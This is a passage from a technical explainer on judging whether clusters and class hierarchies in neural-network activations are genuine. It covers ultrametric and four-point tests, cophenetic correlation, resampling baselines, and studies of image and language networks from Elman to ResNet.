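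In the crossed case, a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square sit at the corners of a unit square. Shapes that share one attribute are 1 apart, and shapes that share none are √2, or about 1.41, apart. Average linkage joins two neighbouring corners, then the other two, both at a distance of 1. The four distances between the two pairs are 1, 1, 1.41 and 1.41, so the pairs join at the average, about 1.21.

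All four sides of the square are the same length, so the first merge depends on how the program breaks ties. If it merges the red circle with the red square, the top split separates red from blue. If it merges the red circle with the blue circle, the top split separates circles from squares. Each tree represents one attribute and breaks up the groups that share the other. If a difference in shape counts for 0.99 instead of 1, the program merges items of the same colour first, and colour always forms the top split.

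A dendrogram alone is therefore no evidence of hierarchy. *A Data Mining Approach for Detecting Collusion in Unproctored Online Exams* (2023) cautions readers about its own trees for the same reason: hierarchical clustering imposes a hierarchy on the data whether or not one exists.

A missing branch is better evidence than a branch that appears. Kuroda and colleagues cite Bryant and Berry's result that a group whose members are all closer to each other than to any outsider appears as a branch under both single and average linkage. So if the animals don't form a branch in an average-linkage tree of class means, they are not such a group. If they do form one, they may still not be such a group, and the researcher has to check the distances.

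### Comparing the tree with the distances

The heights in a dendrogram form an *ultrametric*, which means that for any three items

d(x, y) ≤ max(d(x, z), d(y, z))

The rule requires the two largest distances in every triple to be equal. Merge heights from single, complete or average linkage always satisfy it, so the test has to use the original distances. Cat, dog and truck in the nested case have distances 1, 3 and 3, which pass. The equidistant classes also pass, with distances 2, 2 and 2. Any three corners of the square have distances 1, 1 and 1.41, which fail because the largest exceeds the next by 0.41.

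Yim and Gilbert (2024), in *Fitting trees to ℓ1-hyperbolic distances*, use this excess to measure how far data are from an ultrametric. They also state a known guarantee that, for n items, no height in a single-linkage tree differs from the original distance by more than the largest excess times a factor of log₂(n − 1) rounded up to a whole number. With ten classes the factor is 4, so if no triple of class means has an excess above 0.05, every height in the tree is within 0.2 of the original distance.

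The most common summary of fit is the *cophenetic correlation*, which the software paper *mdendro* (2023) traces to Sokal and Rohlf in 1962. For each pair of items, let d be the original distance and t the height at which the tree first puts the two in the same cluster. The coefficient is the ordinary correlation between them:

Σ(d − d̄)(t − t̄) / √(Σ(d − d̄)² · Σ(t − t̄)²)

The sums run over all pairs, and d̄ and t̄ are the means. The coefficient is 1 for the nested case. For the square, the tree height is 1 for two sides and 1.21 for the other two sides and the diagonals, and the coefficient is 0.5. For exactly equidistant classes, neither the distances nor the tree heights vary, so the formula gives 0/0 and the coefficient is undefined.

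*The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) treats the coefficient as a measure of how hierarchical a network is, but noise can also produce a high score because correlation ignores scale. The nearly equidistant classes in the table above score 0.90, although their distances differ by at most 2%. The tree has three heights to fit six distances, so it can fit much of the noise.

The coefficient also depends on the linkage. *Reliable Agglomerative Clustering* (2019) notes that two linkages can group the items identically and still produce different coefficients. On the square, single linkage makes every join at height 1, so the coefficient is undefined, even if the joins are the same ones that give 0.5 under average linkage.

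Kuroda and colleagues use a ratio to capture the gap that the correlation doesn't measure. The ratio is the largest distance within a group divided by the smallest distance from a member to an outsider. A ratio below 1 means the group is nested, and a ratio well below 1 means it is clearly separate. For cat and dog, the ratio is 0.33 in the nested case and 0.99 in the noisy equidistant case. For a red pair in the square, it is 1, so the pair isn't nested.

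Kuroda and colleagues point out that the test is too sensitive without a margin. If four points are all 1 apart and one distance shrinks by 10⁻¹⁰, that pair becomes a cluster. They therefore let users require a ratio below a smaller limit. With a limit of 0.9, for example, the noisy classes form no groups. The limit is still a choice, so researchers should fix it before they look at the tree.

### The four-point test

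An ultrametric requires every leaf of the tree to be equally far from the root. Real class means may fit a tree whose branches have different lengths, for instance if one class lies unusually far from all others. The *four-point test* allows for this. For items x, y, z and w, compute the three sums

d(x, y) + d(z, w)
d(x, z) + d(y, w)
d(x, w) + d(y, z)

*Bridging Arbitrary and Tree Metrics via Differentiable Gromov Hyperbolicity* (Houedry, Martin-Baillon and colleagues, 2025) gives the classical result that distances fit some tree exactly if and only if the two largest sums are equal for every four items. For each set of four, *delta* is half the difference between the two largest sums. The delta of a whole data set is the largest delta over all sets of four.

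The sums are 2, 6 and 6 for the nested classes, so delta is 0. For equidistant classes the sums are 4, 4 and 4, so delta is also 0. For the square, each pair of opposite sides adds up to 2 and the diagonals add up to 2.83, so delta is about 0.41.

The perfect score for equidistant classes is correct because they fit a star, a tree with four branches of length 1 from a centre and no superclasses. The line from Fernández and Gómez also has a delta of 0, with sums of 5, 9 and 9, even though average linkage produced three different trees for it. A low delta therefore shows that the distances are tree-like, but not that the classes form nested levels or that a particular dendrogram is right.

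The table also includes a mixed case, bird, deer, airplane and truck, in which the animal–vehicle contrast counts twice as much as the other contrast. The joins and correlations are for average linkage, and the ratio is for the pair that joins first.

| Case | Joins | Largest excess in a triple | Cophenetic correlation | Delta | Separation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 1, 1, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
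| Equidistant | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 1 |
| Equidistant with noise | 1.98, 1.99, 2.01 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Crossed | 1, 1, 1.21 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Crossed, one contrast doubled | 1, 1, 2.12 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

In the mixed case, the correlation of 0.98 and the ratio of 0.5 both support the top split between animals and vehicles, which is real. Delta detects the second contrast, which the tree doesn't show. Delta and the separation ratio together distinguish the cases better than either does alone.

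Delta grows with the overall scale of the distances, so researchers usually divide it by the largest distance, D. The result has an upper limit, which *On the Hyperbolicity of Small-World and Tree-Like Random Graphs* (2012) derives from the triangle inequality. Let d(x, y) + d(z, w) be the largest of the three sums, and let M be the second largest. By the triangle inequality,

d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(y, z)
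d(x, y) ≤ d(x, w) + d(y, w)

The four distances on the right are those in the other two sums. Adding the lines shows that 2·d(x, y) is at most the total of these two sums, which is at most 2M. So d(x, y) ≤ M, and the largest sum exceeds M by at most d(z, w), which is at most D. Delta is half this difference, so it is at most D/2.

The crossed case reaches this limit if the distance adds up the differences in colour and shape. The diagonals are then 2, the sums are 2, 2 and 4, and delta is 1, half the largest distance.

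With straight-line distances the limit is lower. For any four points in ordinary space of any dimension, Ptolemy's inequality guarantees that d(x, y)·d(z, w) is at most d(x, z)·d(y, w) + d(x, w)·d(y, z). If both distances in the largest sum equal D, M must be at least √2·D, so delta is at most (2 − √2)/2, or about 0.293, times D. Shorter distances in the largest sum don't raise this limit, and the corners of a unit square reach it exactly. *Characterizing Hyperbolicity in Graphs* (2026) proves the same limit for the hyperbolic plane, a curved space in which trees fit well. A ratio of 0.2 is therefore about two thirds of the maximum for straight-line distances, compared with 40% of the general limit of 0.5.

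Published values also use different conventions, since some researchers double delta before dividing. In *Learning Structured Representations with Hyperbolic Embeddings*, Sinha, Yamada and colleagues (2024) report a relative delta of 0.232 for a CIFAR-10 network trained without a hierarchy and 0.094 for one trained to match a given class tree. These two values can be compared with each other, but comparing either with 0.293 requires knowing which convention the paper used. If the distance is one minus the cosine of an angle, neither limit is guaranteed, because this quantity can violate the triangle inequality.

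Ten classes have only 210 sets of four, so a researcher can test them all, but 5,000 images have about 26 trillion. Houedry and colleagues estimate delta from random subsets, but warn that this can miss a few points that determine its value, such as four points attached far from an otherwise perfect tree. Yim and Gilbert object that delta, as a maximum over all sets of four, cannot distinguish a tree with one loop from a loop alone, and they propose using the average instead. Reporting both the maximum and the average takes little computation for class means. Yim and Gilbert also fitted trees to standard data sets that researchers often treat as hierarchical, and found that the data were far from tree-like.

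### Resampling and baselines

All these measures describe one table of distances, which might differ with other images. To check this, a researcher can repeatedly draw a random half of the test images, compute new class means and a new tree from each half, and count how often each branch reappears.

In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) applied a similar test to common clustering methods. They repeated each analysis 100 times on random splits of the data and compared the clusters using the *adjusted Rand index*, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement by chance. Single linkage was the least consistent method on average. The most consistent methods were K-means++, which assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, and one form of spectral clustering, which works on a graph of similarities. Most pairs of methods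 agreed only moderately on the same data, with an index around 0.5.

Single linkage did poorly despite its good standing in theory. Kuroda and colleagues show that it is the only classic linkage that satisfies their four axioms, provided that tied clusters merge together. Three of the axioms say that the tree must stay the same when the units of distance or the labels of the items change, and that clusters must survive being tightened and moved apart. The fourth says that the method must be able to produce any grouping. None of them guarantees that the tree will stay stable if a new sample contains a few stray points. Gan and colleagues used tables of measurements such as bean shapes and gene activity, so their ranking may not hold for activation vectors.

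Stability is also weaker evidence than it seems. Gan and colleagues found one breast cancer data set where clusters were moderately stable across splits but bore no relation to the known classes. When a tree is built from class means, a large sample makes even trivial differences repeatable. If the true distances are 1.98 and 2.00, enough images will produce the same branch every time. In the crossed case where shape counts for 0.99, resampling would keep returning colour as the top split, even though the distances are almost perfectly crossed.

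Repeating the clustering on new samples of images tests only one trained network. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) compared clusters of hidden activations across separate training runs and found that the images assigned to each cluster varied substantially in most layers.

A *shuffled baseline* estimates how high the cophenetic correlation would be by chance. The researcher randomly reassigns the measured distances to the pairs of classes, builds a new tree, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this many times. The earlier table has only six distances, all nearly equal, so every possible reassignment can be checked. Two in five reassignments give a correlation of at least 0.90, and none gives less than 0.72, so the original score of 0.90 is not evidence of hierarchy.

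Four classes are too few for this test. Even in the nested example, one reassignment in five puts the two short distances on pairs that share no class and scores a perfect 1. The test is much stronger with ten classes. If the six animals are all 1 apart, the four vehicles are all 1 apart, and every animal is 3 from every vehicle, fewer than one reassignment in ten billion produces an equally clean split. Shuffling can produce distances that no set of points could have, so it is useful to also build a tree from ten randomly drawn class means as a second baseline.

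An *untrained baseline*, like the random-weight network that Rauber and colleagues plotted, can also be used to test trees. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) uses ten random starts for each of three network designs and reports both the mean and the spread of the results. The spread matters because a single random network may be unusual.

Untrained networks can share a good deal of structure. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared untrained versions of 79 network designs and found that their representations shared dimensions far more often than expected by chance, although these dimensions differed strongly from those of trained networks. How much training changes a network also depends on the layer. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024), the first layer of a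 trained network could be almost identical to its untrained state by one common similarity measure.

For some tasks the baseline is low. *Seeing Eye to AI?* (2025), which used network features to group similar data charts, found that random weights reduced performance to about the level of comparing raw pixels. The baseline may be higher for photographs. Airplanes and ships often appear against blue backgrounds, so their class means may already be close in the pixels. If a tree built from pixel averages or from an untrained network's class means contains the same branch with a similar separation ratio, the branch is no evidence that training created it.

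## What plots and clusters of trained networks have shown

In 2016, when most researchers used such plots only to illustrate that a model worked, Rauber and colleagues used them to compare trained with untrained networks. They used handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and CIFAR-10, and trained two networks on each. One was a multilayer perceptron with four hidden layers of 1,000 units, where each unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The other was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. They plotted the activation vectors of 2,000 test images with t-SNE and scored each plot by the share of a point's six nearest neighbours that belonged to its class.

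### What training added

For the handwritten digits, the raw pixels scored 89%, slightly better than the untrained perceptron's 84%. The house numbers are better evidence of learning, because the last hidden layer's score rose from 21% before training to 67% after. The first hidden layer of the trained network scored 53%.

These scores support the claim that the vectors contain class structure. t-SNE never receives the class labels, so it can group the points by class only if the vectors contain information about class. A vote among neighbours would often give the right label, so the classes can also be read from the vectors to some extent. Neither result shows that the network classifies an image by comparing it with its neighbours.

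Rauber and colleagues also followed the digits through all four hidden layers and saw the clusters stay in place while some became tighter. The steady positions are weaker evidence than the tightening, because every layer's t-SNE plot started from the first layer's layout.

### What the plots revealed about errors

In the CIFAR-10 plot, the classes overlapped in a central zone, and most of the misclassified images lay there. An automobile that looked like a truck was in the middle of the truck cluster. Among the handwritten digits, a 3 that the network misclassified as a 5 lay next to the 5s. Such plots can help with debugging. For example, the convolutional network made only two errors on a sample of its training images of house numbers, and one of those images had the wrong label.

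However, two images of a 7 lay beside the 1s although the network classified them correctly. Rauber and colleagues suspected that the network had overfitted, with its last step learning to work around a poor representation of these two images. Alternatively, the network may have separated them from the 1s along a direction that adds little to the distances t-SNE uses. A viewer judging by the plot would have expected the network to classify them as 1s.

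The size of the gaps is also a poor guide to accuracy across tasks. The convolutional network classified 79% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its plot scored 53%. The perceptron was slightly less accurate on the house numbers, at 77%, but its plot scored 67%. Rauber and colleagues concluded that clear separation implies an easy classification task, but that a task isn't necessarily hard when the separation is poor.

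Their most convincing result came from the split between dark and light digits in the house numbers. They reasoned that the network would do better without this difference, so they converted the photographs to edge maps, which look similar for dark and light digits, and trained new networks on them. The double clusters disappeared. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points for the perceptron (1,030 more correct test images) and by 0.65 points for the convolutional network (169 more).

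This plot led to a testable prediction. But edge maps also remove colour and smooth shading, which may explain part of the gain. The experiment changed the images and retrained the networks, so it doesn't show what the original networks did with the dark–light distinction.

### Differences that fade with depth

A plot of the last hidden layer can miss differences that earlier layers contain. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, plotted many layers of two networks. One was a 15-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights. The other was a ResNet50 first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then on Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes.

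In the clothing network, trousers were already separate at layer 17, the first layer plotted. Sandals separated from the other footwear by layer 69, and sneakers from ankle boots by layer 101. Shirts, coats, pullovers, dresses and T-shirts separated only near the end, at layer 173. This order may arise because similar classes take more processing to separate, which is a simpler explanation than a series of decisions that starts with the type of clothing and ends with the item. The network was least accurate on shirts, classifying 768 of 1,000 correctly.

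Bags, by contrast, formed two distant clusters up to layer 49, one of purses with a raised handle and one mostly of clutches and satchels. The clusters were touching by about layer 91 and had merged by layers 163 to 173. Hoyt and Owen point out that training doesn't reward the network for distinguishing two kinds of bag.

They then checked whether the difference had really disappeared. For each class k, they looked for the direction in which the images of that class vary most, which is the unit vector θ that maximizes

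Σ (θ · (x_i − m_k))²

where x_i is the activation vector of image i, m_k is the class mean, and the sum runs over the images in the class. Projecting the images onto this direction gives one number per image, and two humps in a histogram of these numbers suggest two subgroups. For bags, the humps were clear by layer 27 and nearly touched in the final layer. But the images at the two extremes of the final histogram still showed two different kinds of bag. The distinction was present in a layer where the t-SNE plot had a single cluster.

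The same method found two groups of sandals, flat and high-heeled, in middle layers where t-SNE had shown no clear split. In these cases a projection onto a single line revealed more than the two-dimensional plot. The method found no such groups among trousers. It is not known whether the network used the difference between the two kinds of bag, because its early layers might detect them separately and later layers might then combine them.

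On CIFAR-10, Hoyt and Owen also trained a linear probe on each layer. The probes' accuracy on test images rose until layer 30 and little after that, yet the t-SNE plot of layer 30 still showed a lot of overlap between classes. Cats and dogs stayed connected in the plots until the network's output. So a linear probe can tell classes apart well before they form separate clusters in a t-SNE plot.

The *guided tour* in the paper's title is an animation of flat projections whose viewing plane turns smoothly from one pair of class directions to the next. Like PCA, it can't pull points apart. The classes looked like comets pointing away from a shared core, rather than the compact, round clusters that a t-SNE plot might suggest. In one late layer, the comets' tails overlapped for test images but not for training images, which Hoyt and Owen took as a probable sign of overtraining.

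The choice of layer also affected which classes looked alike. At layer 30, trucks tended to have positive values along the car direction, but by layer 46 their values were negative. The layers in between had separated these two easily confused classes, so a late layer may no longer show how similar they were at earlier layers.

### Looking for groups without a plot

A researcher can avoid the distortions of a plot by grouping the activation vectors directly. The forum post *Mechanistic interpretability through clustering* describes a very simple method, in which the researcher chooses an example and a stage of the computation, finds the other examples whose activations at that stage are closest to the chosen example's, and looks for what they have in common. The post applies this method to a small transformer trained to add two four-digit numbers, and claims that the groups show where the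 network selects digits and where it handles the carry.

The post offers an interactive demonstration but no measurements, so it is a source of hypotheses about what information is present. These hypotheses would be easy to test. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 produce a carry, so an example's ten nearest neighbours would all produce one by chance about once in 3,000 cases. But if the neighbours also had the same units digits as the example, the stage might represent the digits rather than the carry. A fair test needs neighbours such as 9 + 4 and 7 + 8, which both produce a carry but have no digits in common. Even a clear result would not show whether later stages use the information.

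For large models, researchers can use k-means, the basic form of K-means++. A common measure of the result is the *variance explained*:

1 − Σ|x_i − c_i|² / Σ|x_i − x̄|²

Here c_i is the centre assigned to vector x_i, and x̄ is the average of all vectors. The value is 1 if every vector equals its centre, and 0 if the centres fit the vectors no better than the overall average does.

A high share of variance explained does not show that clusters exist. If points lie evenly along a line and the line is cut into equal pieces, two pieces explain 75% of the variance, three explain 89% and ten explain 99%, although the line has no gaps. For classes of equal size, the share explained by the class means depends only on the average squared distance between those means and the spread within the classes, so four nested classes can have the same share as four equally spaced ones.

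The share of variance that clusters explain also doesn't measure whether the network uses what they capture. Suppose a layer has two independent activations, one with a variance of 9 that never affects the answer and one with a variance of 1 that determines it. Clusters that capture only the first activation explain 90% of the variance but contain no information about the answer.

The same limits apply when researchers compare k-means with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. K-means instead represents each vector by a single centre. Similar scores would mean that the two methods rebuild the vectors about equally well, not that they have found the same features or that the model uses either set.

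Both methods must also use the same baseline. Suppose the average vector has length 3 and the vectors' mean squared distance from it is 1. A single centre at the average explains none of the variance. If someone mistakenly uses zero as the baseline instead of the average, the same centre appears to explain 90%.

### A continuous range cut into clusters

Real activations can resemble the evenly filled line. *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (Tuononen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that recovers transmitted bits from noisy radio signals. For each signal, it summarized the distribution of values in each channel (the output of one filter) of a layer, then clustered these summaries with HDBSCAN.

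At one layer near the output, they compared clustering with and without first using UMAP to reduce the data to five dimensions. With UMAP, HDBSCAN assigned about 24,000 signals to 1,176 clusters, which had no clear physical meaning. Without UMAP, it assigned about 19,000 signals to 139 clusters. These were easier to interpret because some contained signals with very little noise and others contained signals with a great deal of noise.

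Tuononen and colleagues suspect that UMAP split continuous data into separate pieces, which can happen because UMAP mainly preserves links between near neighbours. Results from another layer support this. After UMAP had reduced the data to five dimensions, a minimum cluster size of 7 gave 579 clusters, a minimum of 9 gave two, and a minimum of 11 gave 236. Without UMAP, the same settings gave ten, six and two. With a minimum of 5 and no UMAP, one cluster held 33,063 signals and the other seven held 5 to 14 each.

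A two-dimensional UMAP plot of this layer did, however, show a continuous band along which the signals were ordered by signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the signal relative to the noise. This makes sense because the simulated signals covered the range of noise levels evenly, leaving no gaps that could separate clusters. The study therefore supports a continuous order and counts against running a second clustering program on UMAP's output.

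Tuononen and colleagues also trained separate networks to test whether the delay spread, which measures how far apart in time a signal's echoes arrive, could be read from the receiver. These networks predicted roughly the average value for every signal, yet the receiver worked well across the same range of delays. The team suggests that the receiver may compensate for echoes without computing the delay spread.

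Cluster membership can help to detect unusual inputs even when the clusters don't correspond to separate concepts. In one test, the researchers gave the receiver signals with much longer delays than those in its training data. With the original method of summarizing activations, 15.6% of these signals fell into an existing cluster. With the improved method, only two signals did, but the share of familiar test signals that fell into a cluster also dropped, from 91.8% to 79%.

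When Tuononen and colleagues applied the original method to 12,832 ImageNet photographs in a ResNet-50 image classifier, it left between 73% and 95% of the images unclustered. The classes may still have been well separated. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the sample held only about 13 images of each, which is very few for a method that looks for dense regions.

### Clusters that change from run to run

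Clustering can be useful when images with the same label differ in important ways. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* cites a study in which clustering the activations of a chest X-ray network revealed a large group of collapsed-lung images that showed a chest drain. Doctors insert the drain to treat the condition, so a network that only detects drains would be useless for diagnosis. The cluster gave researchers good reason to suspect that the network relied on drains, but could not prove it.

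The same paper tests how well clustering recovers hidden subclasses in general. One of its data sets has 13 broad classes, each made up of four ImageNet classes. The networks were trained only on the broad labels. The researchers then clustered the activation vectors within each broad class and measured how well the clusters matched the four hidden subclasses, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match.

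The match was low but above chance, so some of the subclass structure was present without labels. The match improved greatly when the researchers assigned subclasses to the broad classes at random, so that a single label covered unrelated kinds of object. They suggest that learning separate features for each subclass may then be simplest for the network. The clustering alone can't confirm this, because it is a claim about what the network uses.

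Three training runs of VGG-16, a standard image network, grouped the images differently in most layers, but their groupings matched the true subclasses about equally well. The groupings were much more similar between runs in the late layers of networks trained on the shuffled classes.

This pattern would be expected if the natural subclasses form a continuous cloud. A program set to cut such a cloud into four pieces will always return four, but small changes in the cloud can move the cuts. Unrelated subclasses have gaps between them, so different runs can produce the same cuts. The number of clusters may also have contributed, since the researchers used up to ten times as many clusters as subclasses, and the extra cuts did not match any true boundary.

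Linear probes trained to recognize the subclasses improved almost steadily with depth, while the match between clusters and subclasses rose and fell from layer to layer. A poor clustering result therefore doesn't show that a network has lost the distinction between subclasses. Clusters in vision transformers also matched the subclasses less well than clusters in ResNets with similar accuracy. A cluster found in one training run may not exist in the next.

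### Stable groups and rare outliers in language models

Repeating a plot on the same network tests a different kind of stability, because only the plot can change. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) did this for two language models, GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B, in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*. These models split text into short pieces called tokens and process them in a series of blocks. In each block, an attention component moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running vector for each token.

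Ning and colleagues recorded the outputs of attention and of the perceptrons before the addition, using passages from old books. They fitted UMAP to 100,000 of these vectors from the middle blocks and then placed 500,000 others in the plot. The two kinds of output occupied separate regions in every run, for both models. PCA also separated them, so UMAP probably did not create the division. This is good evidence that the outputs differ according to which component produced them, but it does not show what the vectors mean. The experiment did not test whether later blocks depend on the difference.

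The overall appearance of the LLaMa plots was less reliable. In three of the six runs that the paper shows, a few distant points squeezed the rest into a smaller area, severely in one run. This happened almost every time the researchers fitted UMAP to 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000. They spent a day adjusting the settings but could not eliminate the problem.

To find the cause, they examined the first 15 of their 64 LLaMa passages in one plot and found outliers in only two. In one passage, a full stop produced the only outlier among 90,068 vectors. The other passage had 137 outliers, all from the attention component of one block and nearly all from vertical bars used in formatting. The vectors from these bars were very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They may have formed a nearly isolated group in UMAP's graph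 and drifted away from the rest.

The full stop's vector was nearly perpendicular to that of one of the bars, with a cosine similarity of about 0.08, but their points almost overlapped in the plot.

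## Class hierarchies reported in trained networks

Several studies report that trained networks arrange their classes in levels, with narrow groups inside broad ones. However, even real clusters in a network's activations may not form larger groups. In an early example of a reported hierarchy, *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) trained a small network to predict the next word in simple sentences and clustered its hidden activations. The top split of the resulting tree separated nouns from verbs.

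### Nouns and verbs in a word-prediction network

Elman's network was *recurrent*. It read one word at a time, together with a copy of its own previous hidden activations, which served as a memory. It had 150 hidden units. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. Each word entered the network as a list of 31 numbers, with a 1 in the word's position and 0 everywhere else. All words were therefore equally far apart at the input, with "bread" no closer to "cookie" than to "chase".

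After six passes through the sentences, the network's output was close to the true probabilities of the next word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92. Elman then recorded the hidden activation vector for each of the roughly 27,000 words in the text, averaged the vectors for each vocabulary word, and clustered the 29 averages. Verbs and nouns formed the two main branches. The verbs divided according to whether they take an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small ones.

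The similarity came from the contexts in which the words appeared. The program that wrote the sentences filled in templates, such as a human, an eating verb and a food, so "bread" and "cookie" occurred in the same places. Elman had built most of the tree's categories into this program, but the network never received them as labels. A hierarchy in the training data can evidently reappear in the distances between hidden activations without anyone designing the network for it.

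Elman reports Tony Plate's objection that averaging could produce such a tree even without learning. A hidden vector depends strongly on the preceding word. Food nouns often follow "eat", so their averages would share a trace of "eat" even in an untrained network. In reply, Elman clustered all the individual vectors and got the same tree, with every occurrence of a word inside that word's branch, so averaging alone did not create the tree. But each individual vector also carries a trace of the preceding word, so clustering an untrained network's vectors would be a more direct check.

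Elman also generated a new text with an invented word, "zog", in place of "man", and ran it through the network without further training. Zog appeared in the tree where "man" had been. The network had learned nothing about zog itself, so its position must have come from the words before it.

Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a similar network on the same kind of sentences. Nouns and verbs separated poorly when they averaged the hidden vectors by current word, as Elman had, but the classes separated well when they averaged by the word the network had to predict next. They also clustered the words without the network, using how likely each other word was to follow them in the text, and got a tree very similar to the network's tree for current words. The shape of the tree therefore depends on how the vectors are averaged, and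 the statistics of the text alone can produce much of it.

Part of the structure in Elman's network was not nested. Within each of the branches for "boy" and "girl", occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly formed one group and those at the end another. Elman describes the difference between two occurrences of one word as matching the difference between two occurrences of another. Word and position thus behave like colour and shape in a crossed structure, and the tree has to repeat the contrast in position under each word.

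### Grouped errors in image classifiers

The first evidence for a class hierarchy in image networks came from their errors. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) examined publicly available networks trained on the 1,000 classes of an ImageNet competition. They used a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts how often a network assigned images of each true class (rows) to each predicted class (columns). They reordered the classes so that similar ones were next to each other.

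More than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks, one for natural objects such as plants and animals and one for artifacts such as vehicles and devices. If the two groups were equally large and the errors were spread evenly over all wrong classes, the blocks would contain about half of them. Each block contained smaller blocks that held most of its errors.

The analysts supplied part of this hierarchy. ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns under more general ones. *Blocks*, the software that Alsallakh and colleagues built, can order the classes by an existing hierarchy like this. Without one, the user runs an ordering algorithm on the matrix, judges by eye whether the blocks are plausible, and repeats this inside each block. The user also chooses how many blocks the program outlines.

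The top division is better supported than the lower levels, because ordering classes by similarity and ordering them by WordNet gave the same grouping, even though the networks were not given the WordNet hierarchy in training. At lower levels, the networks' errors did not always match WordNet. For example, WordNet puts "fruit" and "edible fruit" in different branches, but the networks often confused classes from these two groups.

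The blocks also depended on which visual cues were available. When Alsallakh and colleagues converted the test images to greyscale, GoogLeNet's precision fell by 60 percentage points for fruits and 67 for dishes. Without colour to help separate the groups, the network mistook many foods for tableware, cookware, fungi or fish.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Alsallakh and colleagues also followed AlexNet, an image network from 2012, through training. After one epoch (a single pass through the training images), the largest blocks were already visible in the confusion matrix. Smaller groups appeared in the second epoch. By the end, most of the remaining errors were within narrow groups. Units in early layers settled in the first two epochs, while those in deeper layers took longer.

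To see which distinctions each layer contains, the researchers trained a linear probe on each layer's activations to predict the 1,000 classes and measured how often the predicted class was in the right group. Probes on early layers separated the broad groups almost as well as the network's final output did, but separating finer groups required deeper layers.

The group scores need a baseline, because any image assigned to the right class is also in the right group. Suppose a probe identifies the exact class of 20% of the images and guesses at random for the rest. With two equally large groups, it puts about 60% of the images in the right group, whichever classes each group contains. A comparison with arbitrary groups of the same size would show how much of the score is due to the split between natural objects and artifacts. Alsallakh and colleagues report no such comparison.

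The blocks after the first epoch are stronger evidence, since random errors would produce none. They show that the network learned broad distinctions before finer ones, and the theory of training offers a reason for this order. But the trained network need not apply two distinctions to an image in the order it learned them, and could compute both at once.

Results for separate layers don't show that a network makes successive decisions, because later layers may not use what a probe finds in an early one. Some differences between layers may reflect how complex an object looks rather than its level in a hierarchy. GoogLeNet is deeper than AlexNet but was less accurate on ping-pong balls and horizontal bars, which are narrow classes with simple features. A probe on GoogLeNet's intermediate layers classified these images better than its final output did.

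Alsallakh and colleagues also looked for individual units that respond to a whole group. They scored each unit by dividing the 25th percentile of its responses to images in the group by the 75th percentile of its responses to all other images. A score above 1 means that at least three quarters of the group's images produce a stronger response than at least three quarters of the others. No unit in an early layer of GoogLeNet was specific to wheeled vehicles, but some units in a later layer were.

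Other units responded to classes on both sides of the main division. Some responded strongly to both wheeled vehicles and mammals, apparently because they detected a pose that the two groups share. Colour detectors and some texture detectors also responded to classes from unrelated groups. The network may therefore distinguish natural objects from artifacts while combining features that don't follow the tree.

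### A network trained with the groups

Alsallakh and colleagues then built the hierarchy into AlexNet by attaching extra classifiers to its convolutional layers. They trained these to predict groups of classes while the main network learned the individual classes. The classifier on the first layer distinguished three broad groups, and those on later layers more. For each layer, the researchers chose the groups that its features already separated best. They removed the extra classifiers after training, leaving a network the same size as standard AlexNet.

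| Network | Wrong first answer | Correct class not among the five highest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AlexNet | 42.6% | 19.6% |
| Trained with groups | 34.33% | 13.02% |

Alsallakh and colleagues attribute the whole gain to the hierarchy, but the extra classifiers also sent error signals directly into the early layers during training. They note that these signals can ease training and reduce overfitting, so classifiers for other groups of classes might have had some of the same effect. Comparison with a network trained on arbitrary groups would have separated the benefit of the hierarchy from that of the extra supervision.

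Even if the hierarchy caused the whole gain, that would show that it is useful to teach, not that standard AlexNet had learned it.

### Why grouped errors do not imply a tree

The title's question about class hierarchy can refer to three findings. Alsallakh and colleagues clearly show that the networks' errors are grouped. Their probes support the claim that early layers separate broad groups, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there is no baseline. The researchers do not test whether distances between classes in the hidden layers form a tree.

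A network can confuse classes mainly within groups, such as animals or vehicles, even when the class means are equally spaced. Suppose the means of cat, dog, automobile and truck are all the same distance apart. Most cat images lie close to the cat mean, but a few lie far enough towards the dog mean to cross the boundary, and none lie that far towards the vehicle means. The network then labels every misclassified cat as a dog, although the cat mean is no closer to the dog mean than to the truck mean. Because the errors depend on the few images near a boundary and the means depend on all the images, a researcher has to measure the distances between means separately.

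### Branches in a graph of activations

A branching graph can look more like a hierarchy than a table of errors does. *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* (Purvine, Brown and colleagues, 2023) used Mapper Interactive to draw graphs of the layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Each data point was a *spatial activation*, the list of values that all of a layer's filters produce at one position in an image.

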